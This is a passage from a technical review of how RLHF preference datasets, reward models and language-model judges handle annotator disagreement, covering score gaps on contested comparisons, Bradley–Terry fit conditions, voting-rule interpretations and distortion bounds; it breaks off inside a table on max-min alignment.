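On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Individual participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three accepted a response with pragmatic corporate advice, and two also accepted one about the tension between national identity and business communication. A developer who kept only the most popular response would discard the second one.

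The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. Participants marked 625 of 963 responses, or 65%, as acceptable. If everyone had accepted responses at random at that rate, the chance of a majority accepting a given response would have been

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

and applying the same formula to three responses gives an 80% chance that at least two would have majority support. The observed figure is almost identical. The high acceptance rate is informative in itself, but the 79% adds no evidence that participants agreed about which responses were acceptable.

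Chua and colleagues also argue that picking a single winner distorts how popular each response seems. The first response won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although the second had slightly more acceptances overall (220 against 212). But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place. If the researchers gave ties to the response listed first, that rule alone could have produced the reversal.

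A more basic limitation is that nobody made a forced choice, so the study can't show how often people who choose differently would accept both responses. If each participant's favourite was among the responses they accepted, whenever they accepted any, then they accepted about 48% of the other responses. If one person's acceptances were also unrelated to another's, two people with different favourites would both accept each other's favourite about 23% of the time. This is a rough estimate, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. Measuring it would require asking the same people which response they prefer and which responses they would accept.

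The sample is also small and unrepresentative, with 15 women among the 20 participants. Chua and colleagues think 79% may be too low, because some people judged prompts about regions or groups other than their own. It could also be too high, because the models' answers were sometimes too similar. One model was supposed to agree, one to disagree and one to give a balanced view, but on sensitive subjects they sometimes all gave cautious answers, and someone who accepts one cautious answer will probably accept another.

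The instructions may also have raised the acceptance rate, because participants were asked whether a response was acceptable "in the Malaysian context" as well as to them personally. A participant could dislike a response and still accept it on behalf of other Malaysians.

### How much disagreement concerns values

The taxonomy gives a rough idea of how often disagreements involve values. In MultiPref, one or both responses are refusals in up to 25% of contested comparisons. Since 39% of all comparisons are contested, contested comparisons with a refusal make up at most about 10% of the dataset. The figure for HelpSteer2 is about 1%, and those disagreements seem to be about what the chatbot can do rather than what it should do.

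Annotators can disagree about a refusal without disagreeing about values. When both responses refuse, they may agree that the chatbot should not comply and disagree only about the tone of the refusal. But values can also affect choices in the other categories. Someone may prefer a longer answer to a medical question because they think patients have a right to all the information, but a researcher would probably label that disagreement "verbosity".

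Movva and colleagues measured how much each feature's effect varied between annotators in Community Alignment. The largest variation was over paragraphs and bulleted lists, even though the dataset's makers had asked for responses with diverse values, which should produce more disagreement about values. Most annotators preferred lists, but by the model's estimate 18% preferred paragraphs. The spread in annotators' weights was 0.42 for this feature and 0.22 for the next, which was whether a requested draft came as prose or as an outline.

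At least some of this disagreement over format persists across conversations. Learning an annotator's preference for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of that person's choices in other conversations, but by at most 1.1% on a standard measure of accuracy.

The comparison may understate differences over values. The researchers appear to have rescaled every feature to the same overall spread, so a feature on which responses rarely differ gets a small weight, even if people feel strongly about it when they do differ. Religion is an example, because only a few pairs of responses differ over it, while almost any pair can differ in format. The analysis therefore measures what divides annotators across the whole dataset, and some of their deepest disagreements may occur on only a few prompts.

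Annotators can also choose between value-laden responses for reasons that have little to do with the values. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, so annotators seem to have been rejecting off-topic answers. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left.

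Even a prompt on a divisive subject may not measure people's views of that subject. In PRISM, responses to prompts about abortion differed mainly in whether the chatbot engaged with the question. Annotators favoured substantive information, and on controversial subjects generally they disliked both firm opinions and a refusal to express any view. These choices show how people want a chatbot to discuss abortion, and people with opposite views on abortion can agree about that.

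## What reward models learn from contested comparisons

A reward model could in principle learn where people disagree as well as which response they prefer. It would then give the two necklace answers nearly equal scores, and give widely different scores only when almost everyone agrees on which response is better. Whether this can happen depends partly on which labels the developer keeps.

### A 3–1 split in training

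Suppose three of four annotators choose the concise response and one chooses the long one. A developer who keeps only the majority label trains the reward model as if the vote had been 4–0. The loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the concise response's score minus the long one's. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so nothing in this comparison limits the gap.

If the developer trains on all four labels, the average loss is

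loss = −0.75 log σ(gap) − 0.25 log σ(−gap)

When three of four annotators prefer the same response, the total loss over their labels is lowest at σ(gap) = 0.75, where the gap between the two responses' rewards is log 3, or about 1.10. Widening the gap further raises the loss on the dissenting label by more than it lowers the loss on the other three.

| Score gap | Loss, majority label | Average loss, all four labels |
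|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

If the developer keeps every label, a 2–2 split trains the reward model to give both responses the same score. A majority vote has no winner when annotators tie, so the developer has to drop the comparison or break the tie at random. Some developers instead use a soft label, which is the share of annotators who preferred the first response. Training on the soft label gives the same average loss as training on the separate labels.

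In practice, majority labels make gaps too large, but the gaps stay finite because the model sees many similar comparisons and the majority sometimes goes the other way. If 60% of people prefer the concise response, the correct gap is 0.405. The majority of three annotators favours the concise response 64.8% of the time, which teaches the model a gap of 0.61. The majority of 101 annotators favours it about 98% of the time, which teaches a gap of about 3.9. If the developer keeps only the majority label, hiring more annotators therefore hides the minority more thoroughly.

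Keeping every label solves this problem only if the model can use the text to distinguish comparisons that divide people from those they agree on. Otherwise, it will learn similar, intermediate reward gaps for both.

### Score gaps on agreed and contested comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether real reward models make this distinction. They trained separate reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, some on majority labels and some on every label. They examined the models' score gaps on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset.

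Training the Bradley–Terry model on every label instead of majority labels made it less confident, even where annotators agreed. On MultiPref comparisons where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the model's average probability that its favoured response would win fell from 79% to 67%. On comparisons that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the gaps on contested comparisons resembled those on agreed ones, whichever labels they used. For one HelpSteer2 model, which predicted helpfulness scores directly, though, the average gap was 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.22 on contested comparisons and 0.86 on agreed ties. Among contested comparisons with clear preferences on both sides, the gap was slightly larger, at 1.34.

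The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model could detect these strongly contested comparisons. The AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested comparison as more likely to be contested than a randomly chosen uncontested one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the detector treated a smaller score gap as a sign of disagreement.

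| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Score regression, majority labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Score regression, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
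| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Whole rating distribution | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the response an annotator chose, counting every annotator's label. Skywork and Nemotron are large public reward models trained on parts of HelpSteer2, so the researchers tested them only on MultiPref.

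None of the ordinary models reached 0.5. Nemotron's 0.400 means that a strongly contested comparison had a larger score gap than an uncontested one about 60% of the time. This may be because strong disagreement usually requires an obvious difference between the responses, such as one refusing and the other answering, which can also produce a large score gap. The uncontested comparisons also apparently included pairs that annotators agreed were ties, where a small gap is correct but counts as a false alarm.

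### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. In their mean-and-variance model, response A has reward r_A drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ_A and variance σ_A². The difference between two responses is then also normal:

r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set it to the share of annotators who declared a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a clear preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to negative differences, which favor B.

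The model therefore predicts a probability for each of the five possible answers. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these predictions and the annotators' actual answers:

loss = Σ (observed share) × log(observed share / predicted share)

Suppose two responses have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a clear preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% clear preferences in each direction. A Bradley–Terry model would give both comparisons a gap of zero, so it couldn't distinguish annotators who are indifferent from annotators who disagree.

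To rank comparisons by how contested they were likely to be, the researchers calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

with λ tuned on separate examples. A low value, meaning close averages and wide spreads, indicated disagreement. This raised the AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 without reducing accuracy. An earlier mean-and-variance model, from *Distributional Preference Learning*, ignored ties and the strength of preferences. Its AUROC was 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy was only 53.3% and 57.4%.

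The best detector on HelpSteer2 predicted what share of annotators would give each response each of the five helpfulness scores. It measured disagreement by multiplying the predicted shares for the lowest and highest scores, so a response that some people would rate 1 and others 5 counted as divisive. This model reached 0.648 but was slightly less accurate than the others. It needs annotators' individual scores, which MultiPref doesn't have.

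Detection remains weak even with these models. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 screens 1,000 MultiPref comparisons, 110 of them strongly contested, and its scores for contested and uncontested comparisons follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 55 of the contested comparisons would also flag about 300 others. Only 15% of the flagged comparisons would be strongly contested, compared with 11% of all comparisons.

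The estimates are also imprecise. If the 500 test comparisons from MultiPref had the same proportion of strong disagreement as the whole dataset, they included only about 55 such cases, so an AUROC near 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.08. The improvement of 0.16 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues report is measured against models that did slightly worse than guessing. Reversing Nemotron's rule, so that a large gap indicated disagreement, would have given an AUROC of 0.600, almost as good as the mean-and-variance model.

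Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest using such models to find divisive comparisons during chatbot training, because this is cheaper than hiring several annotators for every comparison. A detector this weak could help choose which comparisons to send to more annotators, but it can't replace those annotators.

### Newer models of the reward distribution

A mean and a variance are hard to interpret when the training data contain only choices between responses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the usual formula for independent normal rewards:

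P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the multiplier could even differ between prompts. A model could then predict every choice correctly while its variances gave the wrong order of which prompts divide people most. The fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' model help with this, because doubling all the values would change how many ties it predicts.

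Fang and colleagues instead add two labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50% has a mean quality of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If the first probability is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2.

The researchers trained on soft labels from MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, and report better results than other methods on all four datasets. Existing datasets mostly lack the threshold labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models or language-model judges. The proof assumes that these labels and people's choices come from the same distribution of rewards. If a judge always gives a response the same score, its labels show which side of each threshold the response falls on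 but not how much people differ about it.

A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposed groups of annotators poorly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) assume no fixed shape for the distribution. A language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A smaller network then starts from random noise and, using those numbers, removes the noise in steps to produce a reward. Repeating this from fresh noise gives many possible rewards for the same response, and these can cluster around more than one value.

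Wang, He and colleagues compared the output with repeated human annotations and found that it had more peaks where annotators disagreed more. This is encouraging, but several peaks don't necessarily mean that there are several groups with opposing views. When the training data contain only choices, the researchers give the winning response a target of 0.5 and the losing one −0.5. A response that wins half of its comparisons then has two target values, whether the annotators firmly disagree or choose at random.

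### Language models as judges

Developers often compare chatbots by asking another language model which response is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave such a judge the same categories of comparison and counted how often it picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Comparisons | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
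| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on contested MultiPref comparisons as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less decisive on contested comparisons, but not on strongly contested ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call contested comparisons ties. Whether it should depends on what the judge is for. If three of four people prefer a response, a judge that calls a tie fails to predict the majority. Calling every contested comparison a tie would also hide the difference between people who disagree and people who have no preference. A judge that estimated the share of people who prefer each response would avoid both problems.

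A decisive judge does more harm when it consistently favours one side of a dispute. In contested MultiPref comparisons between an answer and a refusal, the judge chose the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge favoured that one 77% of the time. A developer with a consistent policy of brief refusals would therefore lose points even if many people preferred that policy.

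The researchers then used their rating-distribution model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They ranked the prompts by the average predicted divisiveness of five leading models' responses and read the top 50. Of these, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, one of the chatbots asked the user for clarification, and that response lost in five of the six cases.

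These cases show that the judge consistently took one side, but they are weak evidence that the detector works, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report how many of 50 randomly chosen prompts would have involved refusals or unclear requests. They recommend restricting general benchmarks to comparisons on which people agree. That would make the scores fairer to chatbots with unusual policies, but the benchmarks would no longer test how chatbots handle requests that divide people.

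### Training on ratings that disagree

Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of handling disagreement affect the finished chatbot. They made five training sets from the same 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train seven open models on each set. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and most had little or no safety training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

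| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

The changes are pooled across all seven models and are relative to the same models before this training. Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and that disagreement is therefore a useful signal.

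Their own results suggest a different explanation, which is that majority votes lose information about how toxic people found a response overall. Averages keep that information. If two people rate a response 1 and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 1 but the average rounds to 2. Averaging still discards disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating.

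The methods also differed in how much data they kept. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, so requiring unanimity leaves only around 260, which probably explains much of its poor result. Majority voting did little better than keeping one rating at random, so the extra raters added almost nothing once their ratings were merged by vote.

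Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a chatbot represents its raters' different views. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every answer, and a chatbot could do well by that standard without reflecting the views of anyone who disagreed with the standard. To test whether the chatbot represented those views, the researchers would have needed to show the new answers to people from the groups that had disagreed.

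### When a method assumes one correct direction

Some newer methods allow for variation between comparisons but still assume that there is one better response. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, modify DPO by allowing the strength of preferences to vary. In simplified form, their loss is

loss = −log(average of σ(s × gap) over the distribution of s)

where s is the strength of a preference and is always positive. The method learns the distribution of s along with the chatbot. If the gap is 1, and s is 0.2 for half of people and 4 for the rest, the first half choose the better response 55% of the time and the second half 98% of the time. Together they choose it about 77% of the time.

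Because s can't be negative, nobody in this model prefers the response with the lower score. Two equal groups with opposite preferences would produce a gap of zero, the same as if nobody had a preference. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

On PRISM, training a small model with one variant of MixDPO instead of ordinary DPO raised its win rate against its starting version from 51.1% to 62.3%. On an Anthropic dataset, the same change lowered the win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%. Imai and colleagues also found that s generally varied most in Community Alignment and least in the Anthropic dataset, and they interpret this variation as a measure of how much preferences differ. Community Alignment's shared prompts would allow a direct check of that interpretation, but the main results compare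 demographic groups and types of conversation, not prompts where annotators agreed with prompts where they disagreed.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, treat each recorded choice as possibly correct, reversed or a tie. During training, they calculate how much the chatbot has shifted towards the response labelled as the winner, relative to the other response and to the average shift across recent comparisons. Call the standardised result z. The three possibilities get weights proportional to

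correct: π_c e^(z/τ), reversed: π_r e^(−z/τ), tie: π_t e^(−|z|/τ′)

where the π values are starting weights and τ and τ′ control how sharply the weights respond to z. The method then mixes three kinds of training. It reinforces the label, trains on its opposite, or reduces the chatbot's preference between the responses.

Cho and colleagues tested a model on MultiPref, a dataset it had not been trained on. The model's average tie weight was 0.081 on unanimous comparisons, 0.090 on contested ones and 0.100 on those that most annotators called a tie. With more than 10,000 comparisons, these differences are too consistent to be due to chance, but they are very small. The model responds slightly to disagreement, but this gives no reason to think it could pick out individual contested comparisons.

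The "reversed" option can also work against a minority. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer concise responses and 40% firmly prefer long ones. Once the chatbot has learned to favour concise responses, a label from the minority conflicts with what it has learned and looks like a mistake, so the method partly trains on the opposite of what that annotator chose. This is useful if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but if the choice was deliberate, it strengthens the majority's advantage.

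Tracking which annotator made each choice doesn't prevent this if the method still assumes one correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between estimating the true preference in each comparison and how often each annotator reports it. An annotator's reliability score is their average accuracy across the possible true preferences. In the same divided population, the method would probably take the majority's preference as the truth and give annotators in the minority reliability scores near zero, even if those annotators would make the same choices when asked again.

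## Whether one reward function can represent a divided population

Reward models have been bad at flagging contested comparisons, but better training might improve them. A separate question is whether one reward function, which gives each response a single score for all users, could represent a divided population even with perfect training and unlimited data.

The answer depends on what "represent" means. A developer might want the scores to do any of these:

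- reproduce how often people choose each response over each other response
- rank responses by how much they benefit people on average
- produce a chatbot that every group finds acceptable

A score can meet one of these aims and fail at another. If 60% of people choose the concise necklace answer, a score gap of 0.405 reproduces that split. But the long answer would have the higher average benefit if the 40% cared much more about the choice. The gap also doesn't measure whether the 40% would find the concise answer acceptable.

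### Reproducing how often people choose each response

When annotators compare only two responses, a single reward function can fit any split in their preferences, because the logistic function can turn a difference in scores into any probability between 0 and 1. Disagreement over one pair is therefore never evidence against a single reward function.

With three responses, the scores have to satisfy a constraint. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In a Bradley–Terry model each gap is the log odds of a choice, so if ℓ_AB is the log of the odds that people choose A over B, the model fits only when

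ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that an exact Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if the log-odds of the pairwise preferences sum to zero around every loop of responses. For example, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 in each comparison. For a Bradley–Terry score to fit exactly, the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which means 69% prefer A to C. But even if every person has a consistent ranking, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

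The failure is most obvious in the following population, which is a constructed example.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, the majority's preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though no individual's ranking is circular. The log odds of each preference are 0.693, so they sum to 2.08 around the cycle, whereas the score differences from a single reward function must sum to 0. Because the three responses are in symmetrical positions, the best-fitting scores are equal, and the model predicts even odds for every pair. Collecting more data would not change this. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a similar constructed example, also with majorities of two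 to one.

The constraint can fail without a cycle, and even without any conflict. Suppose half of people like B and C equally and score A 3 points higher than both. The other half like A and B equally and score both 3 points higher than C, so the two groups never have opposite preferences. Overall, people choose A over B 72.6% of the time, and B over C equally often. A single score that fits those rates predicts that they choose A over C 87.6% of the time, but the true figure is 95.3%. Shirali and colleagues proved that a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, cannot in general be reduced to one such model. A poor fit therefore shows that people do not all follow one score, but it does not show that their values conflict.

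A developer could accept a looser standard than an exact fit. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes no particular formula linking scores to choices, and proves that a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if those preferences are transitive. The population without conflict meets this condition because its majorities rank A above B above C, but the cyclic population does not.

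### When mixed preferences fit a single score

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition without assuming anything about how annotators choose. Let P(A, B) be the probability that a comparison in the dataset has A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. A Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if each response has a positive number h such that

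P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

for every pair in the data. The score is then the logarithm of h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition may fail badly when someone makes the better response by editing the worse one.

A deeply divided population can satisfy the condition, because the condition does not refer to groups. Suppose each person has a fixed ranking of three responses, and two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and four-fifths prefer A to C. The odds are 2, 2 and 4, which a single score per response fits perfectly, even though people disagree about every pair and each person always gives the same answer.

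Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, training finds the closest available fit, which minimises the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the true preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 points when they did not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining error came mostly from the model's form.

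### Looking for cycles in real preferences

Testing for cycles requires at least three responses to the same prompt and people's preferences within all three pairs. Community Alignment has four responses and at least ten annotators on each shared prompt, but it records only each annotator's favourite. In the cyclic population, each response would be the favourite of a third of people, which is also what random choice would produce. MultiPref averages about two pairs per prompt, fewer than the three required. The full rankings in OpenAI's 2025 study are better suited, but a panel of about 17 people can produce a cycle by chance.

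The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (2026), in which designers judged AI-generated graphics on nine criteria. If the designers had ranked the graphics at random, 21.1% of the sets would have contained a majority cycle. The observed rate was at or below this level for all nine criteria, and significantly below it for four. The paper concludes that the designers share a weak common ordering and are not split into factions.

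These results are evidence against widespread cycles, but they do not rule out factions. If 60% of designers rank four graphics A, B, C, D and the other 40% rank them D, C, B, A, the majority preference always matches the larger group's ranking, so no cycle can appear even though the two groups disagree about every pair.

Votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena give weaker evidence, because they compare models rather than responses to one prompt. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its sample by majority vote, but that the votes did not satisfy the stricter conditions for a complete ordering. This could happen even if everyone agreed about every answer, because models are good at different tasks.

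*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) created an artificial cyclic dataset by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Singh and Davidov (*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, 2026) developed statistical tests for cyclic preferences and found substantial intransitivity in real data outside chatbots. Researchers with enough full rankings on shared prompts could use the same tests.

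### What the score measures when people disagree

A single score has a definite meaning even when it can't reproduce people's choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced the term "hidden context", showed that reward scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, if the developer has unlimited data and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative.

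Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why a reward model with the lowest loss ranks responses by their average actual win rate. At that loss, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate. Developers who train on majority labels instead get the Copeland rule, which counts how many of the other responses each response beats by majority.

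Borda counts favour responses that many people find fairly good over responses that some love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three equally common types of people compare summaries of three lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

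The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest score. One score per summary reproduces all of this population's choice frequencies exactly, but the scores rank the summaries in the wrong order of average reward.

The effect on a chatbot would be modest here because the medium summary's lead is only 0.013. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes all three lengths equally often, training would make a medium summary about 14% more likely than either of the others. Training on the average rewards instead would reduce medium summaries to about 2% of the total.

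Borda counts also depend on which alternatives people see. In the cyclic population, A, B and C tie. If the developer adds a paraphrase of B that people like as much as the original, A beats both versions of B and loses only to C. When all pairs are equally common, A now ranks first, winning 56% of its comparisons, while B wins 50% and C wins 44%. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but the developer still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

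Real reward models have a further limitation because they predict scores from features of the text. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other one. Training picks the weights that best fit all the comparisons together, and those weights can be wrong for a pair on which everyone agrees. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

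### Ranking responses by average benefit

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 0.3 on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1, and the other 40% prefer B by 0.9. B has the higher average benefit, by

0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

Each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with a slope of 10, so someone who benefits more from A by an amount g chooses it with probability σ(10g). People in the majority choose A 95.3% of the time, and people in the minority almost never do. Overall, A wins

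0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.0001 = 57%

of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it above B.

The votes hardly reflect how strongly the minority feels, because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. If the minority preferred B by only 0.4, A would have the higher average benefit, but its share of the votes would only rise from 57.2% to 57.9%. The votes would reflect the strength of preferences better if choices were less reliable. With a slope of 1, people would choose against their own preference more often when it was weak, and B would win 54% of comparisons.

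Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that no method can solve this problem in general with one comparison per person. Their proof uses a population in which a small minority benefits greatly from one special response. With a slope of 10, for example, about 4.8% of people could get a benefit of 1 from that response and 0 from the others, while everyone else gets 0 from it and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority almost always votes for the special response, which exactly balances the majority's slight preference against it, so every pair of responses splits 50/50. The special response has five times the average benefit of any other, but no method can identify it from the votes.

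Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the average benefit of the chatbot it produces. With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β is the slope of people's choices, not the training penalty that uses the same letter. At a slope of 10, the limit is 5.0. For ordinary RLHF with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove an upper bound of the square of this, or 25.

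RLHF can do much worse when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting model. Suppose the training data mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, and rarely with each other. The scores then fit the comparisons with C, even if that means ranking A and B in the wrong order. If the starting model almost never writes C, the developer can use the scores only to choose between A and B, and that choice may be wrong. In such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with the slope.

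An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does not rely on a single score. It looks for a chatbot whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted chatbot. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit of 5.0 at a slope of 10, even when the chatbot must stay close to its starting model. Without that constraint, the chatbot would give each of the three responses a third of the time in the cyclic population.

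A guarantee of losing no more than a factor of five still allows a large loss. Nash learning also gives no special protection to minorities. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the method always produces that response when unconstrained, even if 40% of people strongly object.

### Asking each person more than once

Repeated answers from the same person can recover information that a single comparison misses. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) studied how many times each person must answer the same question before a researcher can rank chatbots by average benefit. Their analysis applies equally to comparing two responses.

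If a person chooses A with probability p, the difference in benefit is

(1/β) log(p / (1 − p)) = (1/β) × Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k) / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The term p^k is the chance that the person chooses A on k occasions in a row, which a researcher can estimate from k answers. With d answers per person, the researcher can therefore estimate the first d terms and average them over many people.

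The terms left out shrink exponentially as d grows, so the number of answers each person must give increases only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest difference in average benefit that the researcher needs to detect. Halving ε adds a roughly constant number of answers. A simpler method estimates each person's difference within the allowed range and averages the results. Forcing the estimates into that range biases them, so this method needs a number of answers per person that grows with 1/ε².

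Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can improve on logarithmic growth. A researcher with d answers per person can learn only the population averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that match on all of these averages but rank the two options in opposite orders.

Logarithmic growth can still require many answers, because the constants depend on the slope. In the example where 60% prefer A by 0.3, the method based on the sum would favour A until each person had answered about 50 times. Nobody can judge the same two necklace answers 50 times without remembering earlier choices. A version that varies the number of answers at random needed an average of only 1 to 2.24 per person in one set of simulations, but it still has to ask some people many times. Real datasets have far fewer repeated answers. An early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from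 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, usually on different comparisons.

Researchers can sometimes make assumptions about preferences instead of collecting repeated judgments. Halpern and colleagues report that if preferences depend in a simple way on known features of the responses, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. Even under this assumption, one comparison per annotator is not enough.

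These results about average benefit all assume that strengths of preference are comparable across people. Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone's choices have the same known slope, so a person who chooses more consistently counts as benefiting more. But that person may be more consistent because they read more carefully. If the minority's slope were 30 instead of 10, the same choices would mean that they prefer B by 0.3, not 0.9, and A would have the higher average benefit. A researcher could not tell which slope was right, even with unlimited repeats.

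### Treating each group acceptably

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) was early in claiming that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a chatbot with diverse preferences. Gölz and colleagues summarise its argument as saying that RLHF may follow the majority group and ignore the minority. Because the average can be high even when one group does badly, the "max-min" alternative is to choose whatever gives the worst-off group the most benefit.

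A hypothetical example with three responses shows how this differs from maximising the average. The first response is concise, the second is long, and the third is concise with an optional list at the end.

| | Concise | Long | Concise, then list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 80% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
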